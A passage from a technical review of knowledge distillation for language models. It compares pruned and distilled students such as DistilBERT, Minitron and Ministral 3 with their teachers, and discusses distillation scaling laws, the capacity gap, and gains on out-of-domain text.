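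The ablation is also the closest thing to a same-size baseline. Without the distillation loss, the student would score about 74.0, which implies that the loss closed 54% of the gap to BERT. However, that version still started with BERT's layers and was trained with the cosine loss. A model of the same size with no help from BERT would probably have scored lower, so BERT's total contribution was probably larger. Sanh and colleagues also compared DistilBERT with ELMo, an older model that averaged 68.7, but ELMo has 180 million parameters and a different design.

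### Fewer layers or narrower layers

Later students of BERT copied more of the teacher's internal computation. TinyBERT, from Huawei researchers, learned to match the teacher's attention patterns (the weights that decide which other tokens each token draws on) and hidden states at several layers. Its developers then repeated the distillation on each task. MobileBERT, from Google, kept many layers but made each one thin, and learned from a teacher built with thin points in its layers to match the student's. MiniLM, from Microsoft, copied the attention behaviour of only the teacher's last layer, so developers could choose the student's depth and width. Others later adapted MiniLM to rank search results.

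Designers of such students must decide whether to cut the number of layers or their width, meaning the length of the hidden states. In *What is Lost in Knowledge Distillation?*, Mohanty, Roosta and Passban (2023) distilled RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, into students that each differed from it in one dimension, plus one that differed in two. The table gives each student's unweighted average score across eight GLUE tasks.

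| Model | Parameters | Average score | RTE | MNLI examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (12 layers, width 768) | 124M | 86.4 | 80 | 186 |
| 9 layers | 103M | 82.3 | 68 | 184 |
| 6 layers | 82M | 82.0 | 69 | 278 |
| 3 layers | 61M | 74.5 | 58 | 324 |
| Width 516 | 65M | 79.9 | 62 | 210 |
| Width 384 | 41M | 79.5 | 65 | 262 |
| 6 layers and width 384 | 30M | 77.3 | 62 | 408 |
| 4 attention heads instead of 12 | 124M | 79.9 | 61 | 154 |

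Mohanty and colleagues conclude that students tolerate losing layers, unless the cut is drastic, and that width is the most sensitive dimension. But even the milder of their two width cuts, to 516, left fewer parameters (65 million) than halving the layers did (82 million). The width-516 student is more fairly compared with the three-layer student, which has 61 million parameters, and it did better on seven of the eight tasks. The student cut in both depth and width had only 30 million parameters, yet it ran faster than the three-layer student and scored higher on average. So the results support avoiding very shallow students more than they support protecting width.

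Reducing the student's attention heads from 12 to 4 lowered its average score by 6.5 points. Attention heads are parallel units within a layer that gather information from other tokens. With fewer heads, each one is wider and the number of parameters stays the same, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain the drop. The training must have failed to find a good copy of the teacher, and some of the loss in the smaller students probably has the same cause.

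Performance fell most on RTE, as it had for DistilBERT. Mohanty and colleagues found that performance generally fell more on tasks with fewer training examples, which makes sense if labels can replace missing knowledge. MNLI is an exception, since it has the most examples and performance on it still fell considerably. Both MNLI and RTE require the model to relate the meanings of two texts, so task difficulty probably matters as well as the number of labels.

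Experiments with much larger models suggest that narrowing a model's layers works better than removing layers when the final size is the same. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) shrank an NVIDIA model from 15 billion parameters to about 8 billion in several ways and briefly retrained each version. The version with narrower layers had a lower loss on held-out text (2.049, a perplexity of about 7.8) than the version with fewer layers (2.155, a perplexity of about 8.6). A model of that size given the same short training from random parameters had a perplexity of about 52.

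The choice between narrowing layers and removing them also depends on speed. A processor must run layers one after another but can do much of the work inside a layer at once, so removing layers usually saves more time. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on students of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One student kept all 32 layers but made them narrower, and the other kept the full width but had only 16 layers.

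| | Teacher | Narrower student | Shallower student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8B | 4.5B | 4.5B |
| Speed relative to the teacher | 1× | 1.8× | 2.7× |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 65.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 81.8 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 42.3 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 48.6 | 41.2 | 16.8 |

The shallower student was about 1.5 times as fast as the narrower one and scored only two or three points lower on three of the four tests. On mathematics, it scored about a third as high as the teacher. It recovered part of that loss after instruction training, which included mathematics and code. The narrower student then scored 79.8 on GSM8K, the shallower one 71.1, and the teacher's own instruction-trained version 83.8. Both students were still far behind on HumanEval, another programming test, scoring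 47.0 and 42.7 to the teacher's 72.6. Meta did the teacher's instruction training and NVIDIA did the students', so the HumanEval gap may partly reflect differences in that training.

### Pruning followed by distillation

Copying half of BERT's layers into DistilBERT was a simple form of pruning, and most recent model families with a documented recipe combine pruning and distillation more systematically. In NVIDIA's version, Minitron, developers run the teacher over 1,024 passages and record how strongly each attention head, neuron and hidden-state channel responds. They rank layers by how much removing them worsens the predictions. They then delete the lowest-ranked parts, briefly retrain a few candidate shapes and keep the best. They train that model with the KL loss to match the original's probabilities.

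Distillation repairs the damage from pruning. Sreenivas and colleagues found that starting the student from a pruned teacher worked much better than starting from random weights, and that retraining it on the teacher's probabilities worked better than using the ordinary loss. They also found that the teacher's probabilities were less useful on text unlike its own training data. Since they had no access to the original data for Llama 3.1 or Mistral NeMo, they first fine-tuned each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the text they would use for distillation. This barely changed the teacher's benchmark scores but produced a better student.

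Many developers now distill their models. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling, and Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B on the predictions of a larger teacher. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 was also pretrained through distillation. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies NVIDIA's distillation recipe to a Polish-language model.

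The last of these repeats the claim that Minitron models score up to 16% higher on MMLU than same-size models trained from scratch. That figure matches the next table, in which Muralidharan and colleagues compare their 8-billion-parameter student with its teacher and with Nemotron-3 8B, a model of similar size that NVIDIA had trained earlier without pruning. The student scores 63.8 on MMLU, about 16% more than Nemotron-3 8B's 54.7.

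| Benchmark | Teacher (15B) | Minitron 8B | Nemotron-3 8B | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 111% |
| MMLU | 66.6 | 63.8 | 54.7 | 76% |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 31.6 | 20.7 | 74% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 83.6 | 79.0 | 75.9 | 40% |
| HellaSwag | 84.6 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 36% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.8 | 52.6 | 52.8 | −3% |

The student gained most in mathematics, exam knowledge and programming, and much less in everyday reasoning. However, Nemotron-3 8B is not a fair baseline, even at the same size, because it belongs to an earlier generation and trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, while the teacher trained on 8 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's newer data. Some of the 76% on MMLU therefore reflects better data, which a new 8B model trained without a teacher could also have used. The reduction in training is easier to establish. The student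 needed only 94 billion tokens after pruning, one fortieth of what Nemotron-3 8B used, although the 15B teacher had to be trained first. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that training the whole family of three sizes this way took 1.8 times less compute.

A cleaner comparison was less favorable to distillation, though it tested only a narrow property. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compares Llama 3.2 1B with TinyLlama, a model of nearly the same size and architecture that was trained without a teacher. A classifier reading the models' hidden states reached the same ceiling, 0.831, in both, so Llama 3.2 showed no gain from its teacher on this measure.

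### The gaps in current model families

In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) at the French company Mistral pruned Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, then trained the smaller model by distillation. They repeated both steps to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion, using the 24B model as the teacher each time. They found that the KL loss alone worked better than mixing it with the ordinary loss, and that Mistral Medium 3, a much stronger teacher, produced worse students in pretraining.

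| Benchmark | Teacher (24B) | 14B | 8B | 3B | 3B score as share of teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 108% |
| ARC-Challenge | 91.6 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 93% |
| MBPP | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 88% |
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 87% |
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 75% |
| Natural Questions (questions typed into a search engine) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 64% |
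| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 45% |

Apart from MathVista, the largest losses are on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the model must recall facts from memory. MMLU also tests knowledge, but each question has four answer choices, so a model can often rule out wrong ones or guess. If we subtract the 25% that guessing earns from both scores, the 3B model kept 82% of the teacher's score on MMLU. That is still more than it kept on TriviaQA, so guessing explains only part of the difference. Looking only at MMLU would therefore underestimate how many facts the student had lost.

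The 3B student, Ministral 3 3B, scored 59.2 on TriviaQA, well below its teacher but above the 53.0 of Qwen 3 4B, a larger model from Alibaba. The students trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens each, while Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion. Ministral 3 3B did worse than Qwen 3 4B on some other tests, such as AGIEval, a set of exam questions (51.1 to 57.0). Gemma 3 4B, which also learned through distillation, beat both on TriviaQA with 64.0 but scored much lower on MATH. Differences in data and design between model families clearly affect scores a lot, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the teacher. They do show that a student can score a quarter lower than its teacher on factual questions and still outscore some models of similar size.

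The students scored higher than their teacher on MATH, probably because of which version of the teacher was used. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral Small 3.1 as teachers for the 3B model, one only pretrained and one further trained to follow instructions. Students of the second version did much better in mathematics and code, but almost the same on MMLU and TriviaQA. The MathVista loss is harder to interpret. The students kept the teacher's image-processing component unchanged but needed a new connection between it and the smaller language model. On MMMU, another test with images, the drop from the teacher to the 3B student was much smaller, from 59.1 to 52.4.

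The gaps are mostly smaller after a milder cut. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes pruning a 12-billion-parameter model to about 9 billion parameters, by removing 6 of its 62 layers and narrowing the rest, and then training the smaller model by distillation from the original. The student scored 91.4 on GSM8K to the teacher's 91.7, and 80.5 on MATH to the teacher's 83.5. On MMLU it lost 3.7 points. But on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, it solved 9 of 30 problems and the teacher solved 17, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Thirty problems make a small test, but a gap this large after a cut of only about a quarter in size suggests that scores on easy tests such as GSM8K don't reflect losses on the hardest problems the teacher can solve.

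Nemotron Nano 2 also lost more in other languages than in English. Its average on a multilingual version of MMLU fell by 5.2 points, and by 8.5 in French. However, the European-language average of Ministral 3 3B fell by almost exactly as much as its English score. NVIDIA advertises that Nemotron Nano 2 runs three to six times faster than Qwen3-8B, but this does not measure what the student gained by being smaller, because Qwen3-8B is another company's model and much of the speed comes from an architecture that the 12B teacher shares.

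The difference in size is much larger within Google's newest model family. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters and a pretraining process similar to that of Gemma 3. Quantized, the smallest needs 0.8 GB of memory and the largest 19.2 GB. These models are not a documented student and teacher, but the pattern of gaps is similar. On IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, the smallest scored 94.6 and the largest 98.9. The gaps were wider on the 2026 AIME, where they scored 37.5 and 89.2, and on Terminal Bench Hard, which requires long sequences of computer commands, where they scored 3.0 and 36.0.

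### Reasoning and recall against a same-size baseline

All of these gaps combine the effect of distillation with the effect of the student's smaller size. A controlled experiment at Meta separates the two. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued its training on 60 billion tokens of selected text. They trained one copy with the ordinary loss alone and another with equal weight on the ordinary loss and a distillation loss from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, keeping everything else the same.

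| Average score after the extra training | No teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (six tests) | 26.1 | 36.1 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense (six tests) | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Open-ended factual recall (three tests) | 30.3 | 29.0 |

Training with the teacher improved reasoning a great deal and multiple-choice results somewhat, but recall of facts was slightly worse than without it. He and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's uncertainty. When a text works through a mathematics problem, the teacher is usually confident about the next token. When the next token is an obscure name, the teacher spreads its probability over many options, so the student gets a weaker training signal for the correct name. By that stage the student had already learned most of the facts the teacher was confident about, so the remaining facts were mostly ones the teacher could not teach well.

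The effect of distillation depends on when it happens. When He and colleagues trained students from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. In the later stage, they got better results by applying the teacher's signal only to the 20% of tokens where the teacher was most confident and using the ordinary loss for the rest. That raised the reasoning average to 44.7, but recall, at 29.3, was a point lower than in the model trained without a teacher. Even with ordinary distillation, the difference in recall almost vanished after both models went through the same instruction training, while the distilled model kept a lead of about seven points in reasoning.

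## Scaling laws for how much a student of a given size can learn

He and colleagues compared one student with one baseline at a single size, and their result could change with a different teacher or amount of text. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple note that distillation during pretraining improved Google's Gemma models, NVIDIA's Minitron models and Apple's own, but made another group's models worse. To find out when it helps, Busbridge's team ran hundreds of distillations and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the quality of its teacher.

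### The law for ordinary training

Language models improve in a regular way as they grow and as they train on more text. For a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens without a teacher, Busbridge and colleagues use

$$L = E + (P_N + P_D)^{\gamma}, \qquad P_N = A\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad P_D = B\,D^{-\beta}$$

*L* is the average next-token loss on held-out text. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. *P_N* is the penalty for being small, and *P_D* is the penalty for having seen too little text. (The exponent α has nothing to do with the mixing weight α in the distillation loss.)

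From 73 ordinary training runs, the researchers estimated *E* = 1.220, *A* = 3355, α = 0.408, *B* = 18186, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. Because the exponents are below one, returns diminish. Doubling the text removes about 26% of the text penalty, and doubling the parameters removes about 25% of the size penalty. More text can't reduce the size penalty, so each model size has a minimum loss. For a model with 546 million parameters, that minimum is 2.18, a perplexity of about 8.8.

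### Seven hundred distillations

The models in the study were transformers of one design, with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. They trained on the English part of C4, a large collection of web pages, and the longest runs used 512 billion tokens. Each student learned from a different part of C4 than its teacher had. The students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1, so any difference from ordinary training came from the teacher's signal.

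The researchers varied teachers and students separately, because pairing big teachers with small students would not show whether a teacher's size, its training text or its quality made the difference. They distilled each of six teachers, all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, into students of many sizes within fixed computing budgets. Then they kept four students fixed, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and varied how their teachers split a fixed budget between size and training text. A third set of runs paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and varied how long the students trained.

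The most useful result came from the second set, in which teachers of quite different sizes produced equally good students if the teachers had equal losses. The students' results fell on a smooth curve when plotted against the teacher's loss, so the teacher's size and training text seem to affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Under the law for ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 84 billion tokens has about the same loss as a 1.82-billion-parameter model trained on 36 billion. The two should be equally good teachers, and the smaller one takes little more than half as much compute to run.

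### The distillation law

The formula for the student's loss, fitted to 697 runs, adds a shortfall to the teacher's loss *L_T*:

$$L_S = L_T + g\,R$$

The shortfall is the product of two factors. *R* measures how limited the student is by its size *N_S* and its training tokens *D_S*, and it has the same shape as the penalties in the ordinary law:

$$R = (A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'})^{\gamma'}$$

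The factor *g* adjusts the shortfall for the teacher:

$$g = L_T^{-c_0}\,(1 + r^{1/f_1})^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}$$

Here *L̃_S* is the loss of the same-size baseline trained on the same number of tokens, and *r* measures the teacher's loss relative to *L̃_S*.

If the teacher is much worse than what the student could manage alone, the shortfall *g* is close to zero and the student ends up about as bad as the teacher. If the teacher is much better, *g* grows in proportion to 1/*L_T*^2.5 as the teacher's loss *L_T* falls.

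The fitted values are *A′* = 2243, α′ = 0.321, *B′* = 24181, β′ = 0.637, γ′ = 0.764, *c*₀ = 2.549, *c*₁ = 522.6, *f*₁ = 0.090 and *d*₁ = 1.315. Predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, even when the researchers fitted the formula only to students with a loss above 2.3 and used it to predict those with lower losses. The researchers chose a form for the equation that fits well, but they did not derive it from a theory of how networks learn.

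In one pair of models from the study, the teacher has 1.82 billion parameters and the student 546 million. Each trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or 10.9 billion tokens for the student. The ordinary law predicts a loss of 2.25 for the teacher and 2.51 for a baseline the same size as the student. For the student, *R* is 2.62 and *g* is 0.066, so the shortfall is 0.17 and the predicted loss is 2.42. The researchers also trained this pair and measured a student loss of 2.42.

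The teacher's perplexity is about 9.5, the student's 11.3 and the baseline's 12.4. Measured by loss, distillation closed only about 35% of the gap between the baseline and the teacher, even on the kind of text the student trained on.

### Stronger teachers and the capacity gap

Each further improvement in the teacher helps the same student less. The table shows the fitted law's predictions for the 546-million-parameter student, still with 10.9 billion tokens.

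| Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Student's shortfall | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 2.48 | 0.08 | 34% |
| 2.25 | 2.42 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 2.00 | 2.38 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 1.80 | 2.35 | 0.55 | 22% |
| 1.60 | 2.38 | 0.78 | 15% |

A 7.75-billion-parameter teacher has a loss of roughly 2.00. The student does better with this teacher than with one whose loss is 2.25, but it gains a smaller share of the teacher's advantage over the baseline. The last two rows extrapolate to teachers better than any in the study, where the student stops improving and then gets worse. The curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, and a 1% prediction error is about 0.02, so the law cannot determine exactly where the student starts to get worse.

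Busbridge and colleagues saw the turn in actual training runs as well as in the formula's predictions. In their runs with small students, better teachers eventually produced worse students. The KL divergence between teacher and student also rose with the teacher's quality in every case, so better teachers were harder to imitate. For a student of 198 million parameters, the average difference in confidence between the two models was 1.3% with a teacher of its own size and 9.0% with the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher. Training on 128 billion tokens reduced the larger figure to 6.0%.

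Their explanation is that a strong teacher uses part of its capacity on things the student cannot represent, which leaves less for the things it can. They proved this for a simple kind of model that computes a weighted sum of fixed components, with a limit on the overall size of the weights that stops either model from using every component fully. Suppose that the truth has 16 components, each with a weight of 1, that the student can use only the first four, and that the square root of the sum of squared weights cannot exceed 2. A teacher with the same four components gets them exactly right, and so does its student. A teacher with all 16 must cut every weight to 0.5 to stay within the limit. This lowers the teacher's error from 3.46 to 2.00, but the student copies weights of 0.5 on the only four components it can use, so its error rises from 3.46 to 3.61.

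Transformers have no such explicit limit, so this shows a possible cause without establishing it. A second test came somewhat closer by training small neural networks on a puzzle in which some cases were easy and others required an extra search step. As the teacher got wider, a student of medium width improved and then got worse. Something similar happened when the researchers gave a wide teacher more training without changing its size. This supports their view that the capacity gap is a difference in how much the two models can learn, with size as only one part of it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that, in practice, giving the student a bigger training budget changes which teacher suits it best.

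The gap also turns up in recent work on on-policy distillation, where students train on their own answers. In *SOD* (2026), which trains small models to use tools, a 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion one. But the larger teacher became the better one when *SOD* gave less weight to the steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) found a milder effect, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student gaining about as much from a 4-billion-parameter teacher as from a 14-billion one.

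The rule that only a teacher's quality matters seems weaker in this setting. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted laws for students' test scores and found that adding the teacher's score to the models' sizes halved the prediction error. Quality therefore adds information beyond size, as at Apple, but the best formula in this study used both. For students that train on reasoning written by the teacher, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cautions that explanations developed for soft targets do not apply directly.

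### Why ordinary training catches up

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation cannot produce a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute. A 546-million-parameter student can represent the same functions whichever way it is trained. Ordinary training fits the student directly to real text, so with unlimited text it should find the best of those functions. Distillation fits it to the teacher's approximation of the text, including the teacher's errors.

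The fitted laws show how this plays out for the same 546-million-parameter student.

| Tokens the student trains on | Ordinary training | Teacher with 1.82B parameters | Teacher with 7.75B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 billion | 2.51 | 2.42 | 2.38 |
| 32 billion | 2.40 | 2.36 | 2.33 |
| 128 billion | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| 512 billion | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| Unlimited | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.19 |

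With little text, both teachers help a lot. The smaller teacher's advantage is gone by about 128 billion tokens and the larger one's by about 512 billion. After that, continuing to imitate the smaller teacher holds the student back. With unlimited text and an ideally chosen teacher, distillation and ordinary training agree to within the law's error for students from 100 million to 100 billion parameters. The researchers had not built this agreement into the formula, so it is some evidence that the formula gives sensible predictions outside the range they tested.

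Some students outperformed their teachers, but only when the student was the larger model and the amount of text was limited. As a 1.82-billion-parameter student kept training on the predictions of a 546-million-parameter teacher, its loss first fell below the teacher's and then rose back towards it.

Beyer and colleagues seemed to have found the opposite in 2022, when they reported that image classifiers learn best from a "patient" teacher over very long training. Busbridge and colleagues point out two differences in the published version of their paper. The image teachers had first trained on a large, varied collection that their students never saw directly, and nobody trained an ordinary model on all of that data for comparison. A teacher that has seen text the student hasn't might therefore pass on more transferable knowledge than the Apple experiments could detect, since their students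 drew on the same kind of text as their teachers.

### When distillation is the cheaper route

Few developers have unlimited text or compute, so in practice methods should be compared at equal compute. Running a model over a token takes compute roughly in proportion to the model's parameters, and training on the token takes about three times as much. Take the compute needed to train the 546-million-parameter student on 10.9 billion tokens as one unit. Running the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher over the same tokens takes about 1.1 units, and training the teacher takes about 11. A fair baseline is a model of the student's size, trained without distillation, that gets all the compute used to train and run the teacher as extra training.

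| What the developer pays for | Units of compute | Distilled student's loss | Ordinary model's loss for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student, with the teacher's probabilities already stored | 1 | 2.42 | 2.51 |
| Training the student and running an existing teacher | 2.1 | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| Training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher | 13 | 2.42 | 2.30 |

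Distillation is clearly better in the first case, about equal in the second and much worse in the third. A better choice of teacher improves the second case. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 84 billion tokens is equally good and takes less compute to run, which reduces the total to 1.6 units. An ordinary model given that much compute would reach only 2.46. This is why Busbridge and colleagues recommend a smaller teacher trained on a lot of text when the developer has to run the teacher but not train it. When the developer has to train the teacher but can store its probabilities and reuse them for many students, they recommend a teacher with the size and amount of training text that would be most efficient for an ordinary model.

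Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training for someone who wants a single model and has no teacher. Distillation can take less compute if the teacher already exists, or will also serve users or train other students, and if the student's compute budget is below a threshold that grows with the student's size. In their conference slides, they report savings of up to a factor of three in both data and compute.

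The paper also estimates that distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters as much compute as ordinary training, and that distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to 2.2 takes about half as much. It gives both figures for the case where the developer must also train the teacher, but according to its preceding paragraph, ordinary training always takes less compute in that case. The figures probably apply when a teacher already exists.

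Which student sizes benefit most from distillation depends on the amount of training. In the experiments with 20 tokens per parameter, every distilled student of 198 million parameters outperformed its baseline, while the 1.82-billion-parameter students did so only with the teachers that required the most compute. This was a short training run, in which almost any available teacher is better than a very small student. The researchers also say that larger students are more likely to benefit from distillation, but this applies to large training budgets. With that much training, a small model soon approaches its lowest achievable loss without distillation, while a large one can still improve considerably.

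### Loss on familiar text

Every student and teacher was trained on C4, and these results are for loss on held-out C4 text. They therefore measure in-domain performance and cannot show whether a student keeps its teacher's ability on unfamiliar subjects.

The appendix does include downstream tests. On seven zero-shot tests, including ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and on two question-answering tests with one worked example each, scores closely followed the loss. In the published version, Busbridge and colleagues add that the relation was similar for distilled and ordinary models. A distilled student therefore did about as well as an ordinary model with the same loss, which suggests that distillation at Apple gave no general ability beyond what the lower loss would predict. But on GSM8K and MMLU, which test mathematics and exam knowledge, most of the models scored close to chance. The researchers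 attribute this to the C4 text, which is poorly suited to teaching reasoning, so the study gives little evidence about the abilities on which the Minitron and Meta students gained most.

An average loss can also hide what kind of teacher behaviour the student picked up. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened their students from a tenth of full width to full width, agreement with the teacher's correct answers rose about 2.4-fold, but agreement with its wrong answers rose much faster.

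Busbridge and colleagues did not test the common situation in which developers download a teacher trained on unknown data and distill it on text they choose themselves, but they expect problems there. Where that text overlaps with the teacher's training data, the student would learn to predict words as they occur in the training data, which may not be what the developer wants. Elsewhere, the teacher may give no meaningful signal. They also warn that the fitted numbers apply only to their architecture and data. A law with the same form might hold for court rulings or program code, but the teacher's loss on C4 may not be the right measure of its quality there. Lu and Liu's tests on other kinds of text also complicate the rule that only the teacher's loss matters.

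## Controlled pretraining experiments on text from new domains

Lu and Liu, at Princeton University, ran experiments comparable to Apple's but also tested every student on unfamiliar kinds of text, so their results are more direct evidence about transferable knowledge. Their main student has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They paired it with 24 teachers, made by training models of four sizes (0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters) on six amounts of text from the same collection, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Some teachers are smaller than the student or trained on less text, and one is the same size as the student and trained on the same amount of text.

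For each teacher, they trained six students, raising α, the weight on the teacher's signal, from 0.2 to 1, and reported the best student for each kind of test. The table shows some of these results. A gain is the student's average percentage improvement over the same-size baseline, which had a perplexity of 12.2 in-domain and 15.7 out-of-domain.

| Teacher (size, training tokens) | Teacher's perplexity in-domain | Teacher's perplexity out-of-domain | Gain in-domain | Gain out-of-domain | Gain on 15 benchmarks |
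|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10 billion | 21.2 | 39.8 | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B, 300 billion | 12.5 | 16.1 | 0.9% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.7B, 50 billion | 12.1 | 15.6 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion | 10.2 | 12.8 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 8B, 30 billion | 10.0 | 12.8 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 8B, 100 billion | 8.1 | 10.6 | 4.2% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| 8B, 300 billion | 6.8 | 10.1 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

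The largest out-of-domain gain from any teacher was 8.9%, compared with 4.3% both in-domain and on the benchmarks. Lu and Liu conclude that distillation improves generalisation more readily than fit to the training text.

That conclusion depends heavily on three of the eleven out-of-domain collections. With the 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, perplexity fell by 17% on HumanEval (programming problems), 22% on CodeSearchNet (code with its documentation) and 24% on XQuAD (questions and passages in eleven languages). On the other eight collections, which include court cases, biomedical questions and scientific papers, it fell by 4.5% on average, about the same as in-domain.

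### The share of the teacher's lead

Lu and Liu do not report how much of the perplexity gap between the baseline and the 8B teacher distillation closes, so we estimate it here. Out of domain, distillation lowers perplexity by 8.9%, from 15.7 to about 14.3. The teacher is at 10.6, so this closes about 27% of the gap. In-domain, a 4.2% reduction lowers perplexity from 12.2 to about 11.7. The teacher is at 8.1, so this closes only about an eighth of the gap.

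This method is rough because an average of eleven percentages can differ from the percentage change in an average. The perplexities for each collection, in the paper's appendix, confirm both figures but show that the share varies widely.

| Test text | Baseline | Teacher (8B, 100 billion tokens) | Student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (in-domain) | 12.17 | 8.08 | 11.66 | 12% |
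| Wikipedia articles | 16.01 | 10.31 | 15.27 | 13% |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 24.48 | 16.38 | 23.32 | 14% |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 24.77 | 17.84 | 23.72 | 15% |
| General web pages (C4) | 21.53 | 15.99 | 20.60 | 17% |
| European human-rights cases (ECHR) | 9.24 | 7.15 | 8.89 | 17% |
| News articles (CNN-DailyMail) | 14.27 | 10.42 | 13.58 | 18% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 6.61 | 4.71 | 6.24 | 19% |
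| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 13.54 | 7.95 | 11.28 | 40% |
| Documented code (CodeSearchNet) | 20.79 | 10.58 | 16.29 | 44% |
| Eleven languages (XQuAD) | 12.13 | 5.67 | 9.25 | 45% |
| Generated mathematics questions (DM Mathematics) | 9.33 | 9.34 | 8.97 | no gap to close |

In law, medicine and science, the student gained about a sixth of the teacher's advantage, and a model of its size would have learned the rest of what it knows anyway. Measuring by loss instead of perplexity, as in the Apple figures, lowers the shares slightly, to about 10% in-domain and an average of 25% out-of-domain. The method of choosing α matters more. Lu and Liu used the test results to choose the best of six students, which favours distillation because the baseline had only one attempt. When they chose a single α for all the tests, the out-of-domain gain from this teacher fell from 8.9% to 7.3%, which would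 put the share nearer 22%.

The share is probably largest for code and foreign languages because the training text contains so little of them. A model's skill at them depends unusually strongly on how much text it has trained on. As the training text of the 1.7B teachers grew from 10 billion to 300 billion tokens, their perplexity fell from 41.1 to 6.1 on XQuAD but only from 12.2 to 8.1 on court cases. A student that is trained on a few fragments of Spanish or Python learns more from each one if it also gets the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The teacher adds less for ordinary English prose because the student already has plenty of examples.

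The 1.7B model trained without a teacher on 100 billion tokens outperformed the distilled student, which trained on 50 billion. It reached a perplexity of 11.2 in-domain and 13.9 out-of-domain, both better than the student's, and 8.2 on XQuAD against the student's 9.3. If training again counts as three times the compute of running a model, running the 8B teacher over the student's 50 billion tokens takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training the student. The combined compute could instead have trained the student alone on about 130 billion tokens. Distillation here made better use of limited text, but it did not lower perplexity beyond what a model of the same size could reach without a teacher.

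### Teachers weaker than the student

The 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens had a worse average perplexity than the baseline, both in-domain and out-of-domain, yet it improved the student's out-of-domain perplexity by 4.4%. The teacher did better than the baseline on languages, with a perplexity of 8.4 versus 12.1, because it had trained on six times as much text. The student's perplexity on XQuAD improved by 16%. A smaller model can therefore teach a larger one about material the larger one has rarely seen.

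The teacher with the same size and budget as the student had no such advantage, but it still improved out-of-domain perplexity by 3.5%. Lu and Liu drew its training text from the same pool as the student's using a different random seed, so the two models learned from partly different text and made partly different mistakes. The earlier example with a single weight shows why such a teacher helps and why α had to be low for weak teachers. With α at 1, the 0.7B teacher trained on 10 billion tokens made the student's in-domain perplexity 69% worse, compared with 2.9% at the best α.

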